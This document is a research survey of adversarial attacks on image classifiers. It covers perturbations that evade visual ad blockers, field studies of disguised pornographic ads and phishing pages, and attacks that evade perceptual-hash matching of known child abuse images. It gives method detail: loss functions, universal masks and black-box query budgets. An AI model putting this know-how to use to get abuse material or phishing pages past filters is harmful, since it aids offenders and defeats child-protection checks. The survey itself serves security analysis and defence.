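Tramèr and colleagues tested seven classifiers that covered all three designs. They took average hashing and text recognition from Ad-Highlighter, the network from Percival, and another network (a ResNet) that an earlier research group had trained to recognise advertisements. They added SIFT, an older method that matches distinctive edges and corners in an image to those in a stored logo. They also trained two YOLOv3 detectors, one to find the AdChoices logo within an iframe and the other to find advertisements in a screenshot of a whole page. Different team members built the detectors and designed the attacks, and the two groups did not communicate about this work.

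The test material, taken from ten leading news sites, included more than 800 small images, 59 iframes, and 20 screenshots that showed 30 advertisements in full. Exact matching against twelve stored AdChoices logos missed 33 of the 41 logos in the images, so the matching had to tolerate some variation. In the results below, a false alarm is ordinary content that the classifier flagged, and a success is an altered advertisement or logo that escaped detection.

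| Classifier and what it receives | False alarms | Missed | Limit on the change | Evasion success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average hash, single images | 3 of 824 | 3 of 41 | Up to 3 transparent rows and columns added | 100% |
| SIFT, single images | 2 of 824 | 0 of 17 | Euclidean length 1.5 | 100% |
| Text recognition, single images | 0 of 824 | 1 of 17 | Euclidean length 2.0 | 100% |
| YOLOv3 logo detector, iframes | 0 of 20 | 5 of 29 | 4/255 per value | 100% |
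| ResNet, iframes | 0 of 20 | 21 of 39 | 2/255 per value | 100% |
| Percival, larger images | 2 of 7 | 3 of 33 | 2/255 per value | 100% |
| YOLOv3 page detector, screenshots | 2 in total | 6 of 30 | Differs by attack | 95% to 100% |

The Euclidean limits apply to pixel values between 0 and 1. A perturbation of length 2.0, spread evenly over the 3,600 values of an 80-by-15-pixel logo, would change each value by about 8.5 of its 255 steps. The accuracy figures are not comparable between rows, because the classifiers look for different things in different sets of pictures. Some of the sets are also very small. Tramèr and colleagues write that the frame-based classifiers had no false alarms, but their table lists two out of seven for Percival. The ResNet missed more than half of the ordinary advertisements, so evading it is a less significant result.

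Each type of classifier needed its own attack. Projected gradient descent was enough for the neural networks that classify single frames. When the researchers loaded an altered advertisement and an opaque white box in Percival's own browser, it displayed the advertisement and blocked the box. For text recognition, they built on Song and Shmatikov's attack. In one example, the software read a picture of the word "Sponsored" as "8parisared".

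Average hashing has no gradient to follow, but an attacker can prevent a match by adding a few transparent rows and columns to the edge of the logo's image file. The logo looks exactly the same on the page, but it has shifted slightly within the file. When the program shrinks the file, each cell of the grid covers a slightly different part of the logo, which changes enough bits of the code to prevent a match. False triggers are even easier to make, because lowering the logo's contrast leaves the same pixels above the mean, so a copy almost too faint to notice keeps the same code.

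SIFT also lacks a usable gradient. It matches a point in the image to the most similar point in the stored logo if that point is clearly closer than the second most similar one. The researchers defined a score that measured this gap across all matching points, then lowered the score with the kind of black-box search that Ilyas and colleagues had used on Google's service.

### Suppressing 10,647 boxes

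A page detector presents a different problem, because it doesn't give one answer for the whole picture. Many of the 10,647 boxes that YOLOv3 proposes overlap, so an attacker who suppressed only the strongest box around an advertisement might find that its neighbour was still above the confidence threshold. Tramèr and colleagues therefore used a loss that covers every box:

L = Σ max(c − (τ − κ), 0), summed over all 10,647 boxes

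Here c is the confidence of a box, τ is the threshold of 0.5, and κ is a small safety margin. If κ is 0.1, a box with a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.5 to the loss, one at 0.45 adds 0.05, and one at 0.2 adds nothing. Lowering a box's confidence further below 0.4 doesn't reduce the loss, which reaches zero once every box is at or below 0.4. The margin helps the attack still work when the page a visitor loads differs slightly from the attacker's copy.

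To make the detector find an advertisement that isn't there, they reversed the terms and minimised the sum of max(τ + κ − c, 0). With the same margin, a box with confidence 0.2 now adds 0.4 to the sum, and the search raises confidences until they reach 0.6.

### One faint pattern for many sites

An attacker on the web seldom controls the whole screenshot. A publisher writes the page but cannot change what an advertising network puts in its iframe, and the network controls only the iframe. Neither knows exactly what the other will show, and computing a new perturbation for every combination of page and advertisement would be impractical. Tramèr and colleagues addressed both problems with universal perturbations. They optimised a single pattern on 200 screenshots of news sites and tested it on the 20 screenshots from the ten leading sites. None of those screenshots or the advertisements in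 them had been used in the optimisation.

For the publisher's attack, the researchers laid a nearly transparent mask over the entire page, and visitors could still click on everything beneath it. A page-sized mask would have been a large file that fitted only one screen size, so they optimised a small 20-kilobyte tile and repeated it across the page. The tile had to work when repeated, whatever lay under each copy.

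The mask was 99% transparent, so it could change each pixel value by no more than about 2.5 on a scale of 0 to 255. The detector found 24 of the 30 advertisements in the 20 unaltered test screenshots, and none with the mask added. The mask still worked when the researchers scrolled the page or resized the window in Chrome. They also made a mask that caused the detector to draw abnormally large boxes, so that an ad blocker would have to hide most of the page or stop blocking the ads.

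An ad blocker could look for such a mask in the page's code and remove it, so the researchers also tested changes that need no mask. They used screenshots of sport pages from the BBC's website, 180 to search for the changes and 20 to test them. In one experiment the publisher altered only a white strip of 40 by 1,020 pixels beneath the advertisement, changing pixel values by at most 3/255. This hid the advertisement from the detector on all the test pages.

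In the other BBC experiment, an advertising network applied one pattern to every advertisement it placed on the site, with a limit of 4/255. Tramèr and colleagues report a success rate of 95% in their table of results but 100% in the text, and do not explain the difference. If the rate counts screenshots, 95% would mean 19 of the 20 test pages. The lower figure is safer to use, and it fits their broader description of their success rates as "(near)-100%".

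The researchers could not find a pattern that worked for all advertisements on all sites. They found that the pixels that most influenced the detector were mainly around the advertisements rather than in them. The detector had learned to recognise a page's layout. This helps explain why a strip of white background was enough to mislead it, and why an advertising network, which cannot change the layout, had a harder task than a publisher.

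Publishers can use false triggers to detect ad blockers. Many want to do this so that they can ask visitors to turn the blocker off or refuse to show them the page. Some place a fake advertisement on the page and use a script to check whether it has disappeared. About 30% of the 10,000 most visited sites did this, according to research that Tramèr and colleagues cite. To work against a visual ad blocker, the bait has to be inconspicuous to visitors but still make the detector classify it as an advertisement. Tramèr and colleagues made a small opaque footer that the detector marked as an advertisement on 19 of the 20 test pages, including when a visitor scrolled. A less conspicuous version, hidden in the header of BBC pages, worked on every page they tested.

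### When one user's picture hides another user's post

The white strip on the BBC pages changed the detector's output for an area that the attacker had not touched. Tramèr and colleagues showed that an ordinary website user could exploit this against another user. In their example, a Facebook user called Jerry uploads a faintly altered picture, which appears next to a harmless post by another user, Tom. The page detector draws a box around Tom's post and labels it an advertisement, and the ad blocker hides the post from everyone who has the blocker installed.

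To prepare such a picture, the attacker picks a box that covers the other person's post and changes only the pixels of his own picture until the detector's confidence in that box is high enough. This is possible because YOLOv3 uses the full screenshot to judge every box. Its designers chose this approach because an object's surroundings help identify it and a single pass over the image is fast.

Browsers follow the same-origin policy, which stops one site's code from reading or changing another site's content, and a social network does not let one user edit another's posts. A screenshot has no such boundaries, because it combines everyone's content into a single grid of pixels. The ad blocker has permission to change any part of any page, so an attacker who controls its output can make changes that the browser would not let him make directly. Storey's group had counted these greater privileges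 as an advantage for users, but an attacker can use them too. Agents that operate a computer from screenshots have the same problem, because their screenshots also mix content from different sources.

Tramèr and colleagues give a single worked example, using their own detector rather than Sentinel, and report no success rate. The weakness comes from a basic feature of the design, so it should affect other detectors that process the whole page, but the success rate may depend on the detector and on where the two posts appear.

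The researchers found a related danger in Ad-Highlighter that required no altered picture. The extension simulated a click on any link labelled "Sponsored" to check whether it led to Facebook's page about advertising. When the researchers posted a link to a web page titled "Sponsored", the extension clicked it without the user's involvement. An attacker could have used this to make other people's browsers send requests to sites the attacker chose. The attack failed only because Facebook passes outgoing links through a checking page that the extension could not get past.

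Percival classifies each image separately, so one picture should not affect the result for another. Din and colleagues complained that Tramèr's group had claimed otherwise on the basis of two supposedly harmless images, one of which was not harmless while the other was blank. When Din's group used ordinary photographs instead, Percival displayed both. The version of the study that Tramèr's group published in 2019 is consistent with this result. It demonstrates the attack only on a page detector, and describes the white boxes that Percival blocked as deliberately altered images.

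### How bad is the ad blocker's position?

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that ad blockers operate "in essentially the worst threat model for visual classifiers". They give several reasons, some stronger than others. Attackers can study the model, control the exact pixels and take their time preparing attacks, while the ad blocker must decide within moments and avoid both false positives and false negatives.

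The claim about access is strong for any program that runs on the user's own computer. Anyone can download Percival and run a white-box search on it, as Din and colleagues acknowledge. Sentinel's model was not public, so the researchers had to train a substitute on 2,901 screenshots. They doubted that Sentinel relied on layout as their substitute did, because Sentinel was trained only on Facebook, where advertisements look like posts. Their success rates for whole pages may therefore not apply to Sentinel. Keeping the model secret would probably not have protected an ad blocker, though. The earlier attacks on commercial services worked without access to the model, and anyone with the program installed can query it as often as they like, free and unnoticed.

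Exact control of the pixels also depends on who the attacker is. A publisher's file reaches the classifier without changes in camera angle or light, so this attack is easier than one on a camera. But an advertising network controls only its own frame, and against the page detector it needed a separate pattern for each site. Percival reads images before the browser combines them with the rest of the page, so a transparent mask never reaches its classifier. This gives no protection when the advertiser alters the image file itself, and a change of 2/255 was enough to fool the classifier that way.

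Many simple defences fail because an ad blocker must avoid both hiding ordinary content and showing advertisements. Even with a reliable test for altered images, it would still have to decide what to do with them. Advertisers would alter their advertisements if the ad blocker showed all such images. If it hid them all, a publisher could alter its ordinary pictures and make the site unusable for people with ad blockers. This is a realistic concern, since Facebook had already put hidden "Sponsored" labels in ordinary posts. However, a publisher that ruins its own pages may lose visitors, and Tramèr and colleagues assume that publishers generally want to avoid this.

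They also compare ad blocking with CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites use to keep out automated programs. Software has learned to read these words, but distorted advertising labels are a harder problem for an ad blocker. A publisher can test each label on the actual ad blocker, whereas the designer of a CAPTCHA does not have the attacker's model and must guess which distortions will confuse it. Reading words where there are none also harms an ad blocker, but not a program that solves CAPTCHAs.

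Time is the weakest part of the argument, because only some of the classifiers were slow. Text recognition took 100 milliseconds per image and delayed certain pages by 14 seconds, and the page detector handled about 1.5 screenshots per second on an ordinary processor. But Percival added only 178 milliseconds (4.55%) to the median loading time in Chromium, which leaves some time for a fast defence. Din and colleagues mention randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers. With 100 copies at 11 milliseconds each, a single image would take more than a second.

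The main defense Percival's developers offered against the attacks was to replace the model often. They trained a different network, MobileNetV2, on the same images in nine minutes, and it correctly classified all the altered images that Tramèr's group made for Percival. A small model is also easy to send to users. They argued that if every update forces advertisers to start again, evasion takes more work, even if it remains possible.

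The experiment shows that those particular images did not transfer to the new network, but it doesn't show that the network was any harder to attack, because nobody made new images for it. Advertisers would receive the updated model along with users and could repeat the search. Tramèr and colleagues had already objected that retraining takes more resources than generating new attacks. An advertiser could also optimise an image against several networks together, which had improved transfer in the experiments on Clarifai. Frequent updates would still have some practical value, because advertisers would have to monitor each release and replace their images, and some might decide that the extra revenue wasn't worth the effort.

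The study most clearly refuted the reasoning behind perceptual ad blocking. Storey's group had expected that any change strong enough to defeat a visual ad blocker would annoy every visitor or obscure a legally required label. They had considered noisy labels like those in CAPTCHAs, and thought that fuzzy matching and text recognition would cope with them. Changing pixel values by two or three steps out of 255 bothers nobody and leaves the label readable, so publishers would have neither a commercial nor a legal reason to avoid it. Tramèr and colleagues ran these attacks in their own tests and do not report any publisher using one.

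### What became of the programs

Facebook's changes to its page code made Ad-Highlighter unreliable without any adversarial images. By late 2018 the disguised labels regularly defeated it, and a change to the link behind the label broke its check for Facebook's page about advertising. Din's group published Percival's code, data and trained models. They reported testing it in Chromium and Brave but did not report releasing it to the browsers' ordinary users. They also suggested that a crawler could use Percival to find advertisements for filter lists.

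Adblock Plus introduced Sentinel in 2018 as "only at its earliest stage", and it was still unreleased when Tramèr's group published their study the next year. Adblock Plus's parent company, eyeo, later began Project Moonshot. eyeo (2022) called this the first commercial use of machine learning to detect online advertisements and claimed that such systems were harder to circumvent, but gave no measurements. eyeo didn't mention Sentinel in the announcement, and its *Project Moonshot* describes the project as the company's first use of machine learning for this purpose.

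The new project seems to have returned to analysing page code. According to Ad-Shield, a vendor with a commercial interest in the subject, Moonshot analysed the structure of pages and their network traffic, and learned from existing filter lists. Ad-Shield also argues that ad blockers have little need for artificial intelligence, because most advertisements still come from outside addresses that a filter list can block.

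## What evaders did in practice: illicit advertising and phishing pages, 2018 to 2024

Researchers, not offenders, made the optimised images that misled ad blockers and commercial image services. Someone trying to get a prohibited picture or a fake login page past a filter has little reason to compute an invisible change if a visible one gets through just as often and takes less work.

### Do attackers need invisible changes?

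Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most research on defences assumed rules that real attackers don't follow. In well over fifty papers, the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may alter it only within a small limit. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and found no compelling example.

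Gilmer and colleagues found many attackers with more freedom in what they submit. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get it past copyright matching, but the viewers want the stream to succeed and will tolerate a cropped picture. Someone who posts an intimate picture to harass a person only needs that person to remain recognisable. Email spammers often compose a new image around their advertisement, so there is no original to compare it with. Gilmer and colleagues count all these inputs as adversarial examples if the attacker designed them to cause an error.

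An attacker may also have an easier option than designing an adversarial example. Knocking over a stop sign, for instance, is simpler than computing a subtle pattern of stickers that makes a self-driving car miss it. The simplest attack on a filter is to submit unaltered pictures and hope that it misclassifies one, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Many defences against small perturbations increase errors on ordinary pictures, which makes this attack more likely to work.

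Gilmer and colleagues also tested a network that Mądry's group had trained to resist small changes to handwritten digits. Nobody had yet broken this defence within its perturbation budget. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the budget but changed only the background, so the digits stayed readable, and every attack succeeded. In another test, they drew a line across each digit at a random angle. They found an error after a median of six queries, without knowing the model's weights, design or training data.

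Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of the argument. In his view, the share of ordinary pictures that a model gets wrong matters less for security than whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them and reuse them on other models. Optimised perturbations have an advantage here because they can work on the particular picture that the attacker wants to publish, while the test set attack depends on luck. Goodfellow also thought designers should estimate how often attacks will occur. In one comparison, a defended network was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

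Ad blocking, which Tramèr and colleagues studied, comes close to the example that Gilmer's group could not find, because the page has to look normal to every visitor. But the change only has to be unobtrusive, and the advertiser can design a new advertisement instead of altering an existing one.

### Disguised pornographic advertisements

Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, looked for altered images that offenders were actually using. They studied pornographic pictures that advertised sex apps, gambling sites and other illicit businesses on the Chinese forum site Baidu Tieba and the Chinese microblogging service Sina Weibo. Between March and August 2018, they downloaded 4,042,698 images. Their crawler repeatedly checked the newest posts on busy Tieba forums to collect images before moderators deleted them.

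The researchers built a tool called Malèna to find the advertisements, using two things that a promoter can't easily hide. The picture has to carry contact details, and some of its sexual content must remain visible to attract customers. Malèna worked as follows:

1. Discard any image without text or a QR code.
2. Find each person in the image and mark which pixels belong to the body.
3. Classify each of these regions separately, so that noise or stickers elsewhere have less influence.
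4. Submit the remaining images to filters from Google, Baidu, Clarifai and Yahoo, and keep those that at least one filter misses.

In a test on 500 images, Malèna found 212 of the 250 disguised advertisements and wrongly flagged 21 of the other 250 images. It flagged 4,353 images in the full collection, or about one in 930. Disguised advertisements were much rarer there than in the test, so the test can't show how many of the 4,353 were false alarms. The researchers describe more than 4,000 as confirmed.

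Promoters had used these alterations:

| Alteration | Images | Share of the 4,353 |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 2,130 | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 1,517 | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 1,083 | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 829 | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 160 | 3.7% |
| Overlaid texture | 132 | 3.0% |
| Transparency and overlay | 46 | 1.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because promoters combined alterations, and 816 images had at least three. Most of these changes are obvious to a viewer, but they work because a filter's network relies on edges and colours. Noise and texture hide the edges under fine detail, while blurring weakens them. When the researchers applied five of the alterations to 250 undisguised pornographic pictures, detection by Google's and Yahoo's filters got worse. Both filters performed best with a red tint, the one closest to skin, which suggests that they used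 skin colour to detect pornography.

Yahoo's filter detected 39.7% of the advertisements, Baidu's 35.5%, Google's about 30% and Clarifai's 28.5%, while 35.6% got past all four. These figures understate the filters' performance because Malèna discarded every image that all four caught. If it had discarded as many images as it kept, Google's true detection rate would have been about 65%. The collection also lacks images that the platforms removed before the crawler arrived.

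Yuan and colleagues then checked for optimised perturbations by looking for images that passed all four filters with almost no visible alteration. They found none. To check that Malèna could have found such images, they made 200 optimised examples that Yahoo's model classified as harmless, and Malèna detected 196 of them. The researchers concluded that the promoters probably used a fixed set of alterations rather than gradients.

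This is good evidence that optimised images were uncommon in these advertisements. But the researchers could have missed an image optimised against a single filter, because they only looked for images that passed all four. Perturbations often transfer poorly, so Google's filter might have caught an image that fooled Baidu's. The 200 test images were also designed to fool Yahoo's model, not Malèna.

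Promoters' methods help explain why they could manage without optimisation. The largest campaign used 1,314 accounts to post 1,325 different images over three months, and 1,238 of those images were variants of one picture. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 accounts in the whole Tieba collection. A promoter with many disposable accounts can post easily made variants and accept that moderators will remove most of them. This is close to the test set attack, except that the pictures are visibly altered.

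Promoters disguised the contact details too. In more than 200 images, they replaced words such as the name of a messaging app with slang or similar-sounding characters. For example, they called QQ "penguin", after its logo. ZBar, a widely used open-source reader, could not read 595 of the 1,430 QR codes, but customers could still scan them with WeChat.

The study covers two platforms in a country with strict rules against sexual content, so promoters there have a strong reason to disguise it. A smaller search on Twitter found only six such advertisements among 80,000 images.

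### How phishing detectors compare pages with known brands

A phishing page imitates a trusted site so that visitors will enter a password or card number. Browsers block pages whose addresses are on a list of known phishing sites, but a new page won't be on the list yet. Some detectors therefore also examine what the page looks like.

*Attacking logo-based phishing detectors with adversarial perturbations* (2023) describes a detector that looks for a known logo on a page and then checks the page's address. If the page displays PayPal's logo but its address doesn't belong to PayPal, the detector classifies it as phishing. The detector needs a stored set of logos, which is manageable because attackers typically imitate only about 200 brands. Other detectors compare a screenshot of the whole page with screenshots of genuine pages.

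Both designs have the same weakness. If the detector doesn't recognise the brand, it may classify the page as an unfamiliar but harmless site. The phisher therefore wants a page that closely resembles the brand's to the victim but that the model fails to match. Phishers have a better reason than sellers of pornography to use small perturbations, because visible damage may warn the victim.

Such perturbations worked in the laboratory. The 2023 study tested three deep-learning models for recognising logos, including two new ones that performed about as well as the best existing designs. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) report in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* that the study evaded logo-based detectors with imperceptible changes. They point out that the detectors came from research and that the accompanying user test showed people only logos. The test therefore could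 not establish whether a complete phishing page would have deceived them.

### Real pages that passed a commercial detector

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), written by academics and practitioners, examined what attackers did outside the laboratory. One of its three case studies used 100 phishing pages that had evaded a detector. Draganovic and colleagues report that the security company in that research recorded over 9,000 evasions in one month. Some of the pages had alterations that people could easily recognise.

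The title states the group's position, but the evidence is only that the group could not identify an attacker who computed gradients, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). Two of its members, Anderson and Roundy, later gave a talk on real phishing pages. Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* reports that the talk covered eleven evasion tactics and measurements of how far phishers automated their attacks.

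Draganovic and colleagues describe in more detail one commercial detector, run by a company they call "Sigma", and the pages it missed. The detector compares each page with the sites of known brands and takes the highest confidence score from its models. It marks pages with high scores as phishing, because they probably imitate a brand, and treats pages with low scores as harmless. Pages in between go into a queue for human analysts, and the company uses them to improve the detector. Vendors generally set such systems to avoid false alarms, which lets more phishing pages through.

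Sigma gave the researchers hundreds of screenshots from late 2022. Analysts had confirmed that all of them showed phishing pages. The researchers judged most of the pages poorly made, and chose 18 screenshots for a user study. A fake LinkedIn page used an unsuitable font, a Yahoo page had stretched elements, and a Facebook page lacked its footer. Two Uber pages had an outdated or unfamiliar design.

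These differences may have lowered the detector's score, but they don't prove that anyone was trying to evade it. A phisher may have copied an old version of the page or worked carelessly. Draganovic and colleagues call every page that passed the detector's stricter threshold "adversarial", whatever its maker intended. Some of these pages may not be adversarial examples under the narrower definition, which requires a deliberate alteration.

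Phishing kits, the ready-made software that criminals use to build these pages, provide better evidence of intent. Push Security's *Visual obfuscation* describes kits that can vary a page's layout, background, logos and colours to avoid visual matching. This automatic variation requires no gradient and no knowledge of the detector's model. Push Security sells protection against phishing and does not measure how many attackers use these features.

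All of Sigma's pages came from the middle of the detector's range of scores, which also limits what they can show about optimised attacks. A page optimised to score very low would have stayed out of the queue, so neither the analysts nor the researchers would have seen it. A page optimised to score just below the upper threshold might have been in the sample, but could have been hard to identify. One fake Instagram page looked exactly like the original to the researchers, yet the detector had not been confident enough to block it. A hidden perturbation or an ordinary model error could explain this, and it is impossible to tell which by looking at the screenshot.

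The company can count a missed phishing page only after an analyst, a victim or another detector has identified it. Any collection of known evasions is therefore less likely to include rare or carefully targeted attacks than mass-produced pages.

### Whether people notice the fake pages

A phishing page that gets past the detector is useful to a phisher only if it also deceives a person. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people screenshots of the 18 phishing pages and two genuine ones. To avoid making participants suspicious, the researchers did not mention phishing. They asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that each screenshot showed a popular brand's web page.

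The average rating for the phishing pages was about 4, and the first five scored about 4.5. A Netflix page that looked nothing like the original averaged only about 2.8 among men and 3.3 among women. People who knew a brand were slightly more likely to accept a fake page than people who didn't. Participants with a strong interest in computing were as trusting as others at first, but became more sceptical later.

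The order of the pages makes the comparison between good and bad fakes less reliable. The researchers put the most convincing pages first so that poor ones wouldn't alert participants early, so ratings may have fallen partly because people had grown suspicious. Participants could also have agreed with the statement simply because they recognised the logo. Only two pages were genuine, and both came from brands that did not appear among the fakes, so the ratings don't measure how well people could tell a real page from its imitation.

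*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern with familiar brands. People who said they visited a brand's site more often were less accurate at detecting phishing, and the researchers think overconfidence is the likely cause. Neither result shows that visible flaws do the phisher no harm, but a page can deceive many people without being a perfect copy. This weakens the case for invisible changes even in phishing, where the attacker has the most reason to preserve the page's appearance.

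### Evidence from other fields and later years

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) surveyed people who work with machine learning and found that evasion occurred in practice, as did poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data. Ordinary security problems such as access control still seemed to cause more concern. A report of evasion also doesn't show whether the attacker optimised anything.

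Recent work has added little direct observation of attackers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns software that detects network intrusions, still cites Apruzzese's finding that there was no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients. It argues that intruders usually can't inspect or query the detector, and that network traffic is harder to alter freely. These reasons apply less well to images, because anyone can download an open image model and an uploader controls every pixel of the file.

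*VMODA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an image moderation system designed for offenders who use simple tactics. It describes prohibited content that is hard to detect because it sits in a small detail, a collage of several images, or a combination of picture and text. The researchers chose to focus on these tactics instead of sophisticated evasion, so the paper doesn't show how common either is. The field studies of 2018 and 2022 predate the vision-language models that now moderate some images, and offenders may have changed their methods as the filters changed.

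## Matching known illegal images by perceptual hash, 2021 to 2026

Platforms use moderation classifiers on new pictures. To find child sexual abuse material, they also check whether an upload is a copy of a picture that child-protection groups have already identified. The platform keeps a list of perceptual hashes of these known pictures, computes the same kind of hash for each upload, and looks for a close match. It doesn't have to store or exchange the pictures themselves.

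A cryptographic hash, the ordinary kind of file fingerprint, changes completely when a single bit of the file changes, so it misses a copy that a website has resized or compressed. Perceptual hashes tolerate such changes, but the platform must decide how much difference to accept.

### The matching threshold

Let h(x) be the hash of an upload and h(x₁) to h(x_N) the N hashes on the list. The program flags the upload if

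D(h(x), h(xᵢ)) ≤ T for at least one i

Here T is the threshold and D is the distance between two hashes, usually the number of differing bits. Raising T catches more altered copies but flags more unrelated pictures. A longer list of known hashes also causes more false matches, because each upload could match more entries by accident.

*Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) compared about 50 million pairs of photographs. With PDQ, a 256-bit hash from Facebook, two unrelated pictures differed on average in about half the bits, or 128. A matching threshold of 70 bits is well below that average but still produces false matches. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) found that, with a list of 100,000 pictures, this threshold wrongly flagged about 0.02% of unrelated ones. WhatsApp users shared 4.5 billion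 pictures a day in 2017, so that rate would mean about 1 million false matches daily. The estimate rises to 130 million at a threshold of 85 and 1.6 billion at 90.

Jain and colleagues assumed that one in 10,000 shared pictures was illegal, or 450,000 a day. Even if the matcher caught all of them at a threshold of 70, it would flag about two innocent pictures for each illegal one. These figures come from a public photo collection and the researchers' own settings, so they are not any platform's error rates.

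### PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash

Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA in 2009. They later gave it to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of abuse material from platforms. Companies must sign a confidentiality agreement to use PhotoDNA, but outsiders have worked out much of its design. According to *Squint Hard Enough* (Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, 2023), PhotoDNA shrinks the picture to 26 by 26 grey pixels, divides it into 36 overlapping areas, and adds up the changes in brightness in four directions within each area. The resulting 144 numbers describe where the picture's edges are. The thresholds that platforms use with PhotoDNA are not public.

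Facebook published PDQ's design and code in 2019. PDQ shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 grey pixels and represents it as a sum of wave patterns, using the same transform as JPEG compression. It keeps 256 of the coarser patterns and writes 1 for each pattern whose value is above the median and 0 for the others, much like the average hash.

NeuralHash, which Apple presented in 2021, uses a neural network with 1.8 million weights. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) explains that the network turns a picture into 128 numbers. A second step then produces one bit for each of 96 fixed boundaries, depending on which side of the boundary these numbers lie. Apple trained the network to produce similar numbers for altered versions of the same picture and different numbers for different pictures.

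NeuralHash is a neural network, so anyone with a copy can calculate its gradients and use them to search for an alteration. PhotoDNA and PDQ include steps that provide no usable gradient, so an attacker has to estimate one from the hash values.

### Apple's plan to scan on the device

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the provider's server can't hash the pictures in it. In client-side scanning, the user's device computes the hash before it encrypts or uploads the picture. Apple proposed this in August 2021 for photographs that users were about to upload to its iCloud storage service.

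Under Apple's plan, the device would have compared each hash with an encrypted list from NCMEC and other child-protection agencies, and attached the encrypted result to the upload. The device could not have determined whether a picture matched. Apple could have decrypted low-resolution copies of the matching pictures for a person to review, but only after an account reached a set number of matches.

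This design kept the list secret but put the hash function on every user's device. Struppek's group extracted the network and its 96 boundaries from a Mac. An attacker with the program can therefore compute as many hashes as they like without uploading anything, and measure how much each alteration changes the hash. But they can't confirm that a particular picture is on the list, or rule out that an altered copy matches a different entry.

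Critics also warned that governments would press Apple to search for other content and that users could not check what was on the list. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

### Evasion under test

All the researchers tested ordinary photographs on their own copies of the hash functions, and none used illegal images or a platform's live system.

Jain and colleagues assumed that the attacker could read the hash of any picture but didn't know how the program computed it. They estimated gradients as Ilyas and colleagues had for Google's image service, but used the distance between hashes instead of a label's score. They tested PDQ and four simpler hashes, with 10,000 attacks on each. Every attack succeeded except one, on the average hash, even at thresholds that would flag hundreds of millions of innocent pictures a day.

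The researchers think that perceptual hashes may be inherently vulnerable, because a hash designed to change gradually with the picture also shows an attacker whether an alteration is working. They could calculate the smallest alteration needed for a simplified hash that uses wave patterns but doesn't convert the results to bits. This hash has the form h(x) = Ax, where the rows of the matrix A have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. For an alteration d, the hash moves by

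‖A(x + d) − Ax‖ = ‖Ad‖ ≤ ‖d‖

An alteration must therefore be at least as long as the threshold T to evade this hash. This protects the matcher against little more than very small changes. With the highest threshold tested, 1.6, and a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the minimum is a typical change of 1.6/32 = 0.05 per pixel, or about 13 of the 255 brightness steps.

Adding altered copies to the list would probably not solve the problem. When the researchers attacked the same picture 50 times, the resulting hashes differed from each other by about as much as the matching threshold. Apple's rule of waiting for several matches might not help either. In a simple model, the system was about as likely to flag a user who shared 100 altered illegal pictures among 1,000 as a user who shared none.

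Struppek and colleagues had full access to NeuralHash and changed the hash of all 10,000 pictures they tried. They counted a single flipped bit as success, although that would evade only a matcher that required identical hashes. The attack also changed more than half of the 96 bits for every picture when they required this, and the pictures still looked much like the originals. Ordinary edits that need no knowledge of the model also changed many bits, but moderate compression changed only about 2% of bits.

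### A study that found the hashes robust

In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024), Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had given attackers unrealistic freedom. They limited the attacker to about 5,000 queries per picture, required at least 30% of the hash bits to change, and capped the typical (root mean square) change per pixel at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under these conditions, they reported "notable robustness" for PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash against black-box evasion.

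The table compares their conditions with those of the earlier studies. The query counts for Prokos's attacks are Madden's figures.

| Attack | Attacker's access | Change required in the hash | Limit on image damage | Queries per picture | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, evading PDQ | Hash values | More than 70, 85 or 90 of 256 bits (27% to 35%) | Raised until the attack works | Up to 8 million | 100% |
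| Struppek and colleagues, evading NeuralHash | Full model | From one bit to over half | No fixed limit | Not limited | 100% |
| Madden and colleagues, evasion | Hash values | At least 30% of bits | 0.1 | About 5,000 | PhotoDNA 92%, NeuralHash 28%, PDQ 1% |
| Struppek and colleagues, false match on NeuralHash | Full model | Identical to a listed hash | No fixed limit | Not limited | 90.8% |
| Prokos and colleagues, false match on PDQ | Hash values | Within 90 of 256 bits (35%) | No fixed limit | About 600,000 | 30 of 30 |
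| Prokos and colleagues, false match on PhotoDNA | Hash values | Distance below 1,800 | No fixed limit | About 2 million | 17 to 27 of 30 |
| Madden and colleagues, false match | Hash values | Within 10% of bits | 0.1 | About 5,000 | 0% for all three |

At Jain's highest threshold, the attack evaded PDQ on 73.4% of pictures with a typical change of at most 0.1, while Madden's best result under the same damage limit was 1%. The threshold doesn't explain the difference, because Jain's required a larger change in the hash than Madden's did. The attack methods differ, but the main reason is probably the number of queries. Jain's search could use up to 8 million, although most pictures needed a few hundred thousand (a few hundred rounds of 800 queries each).

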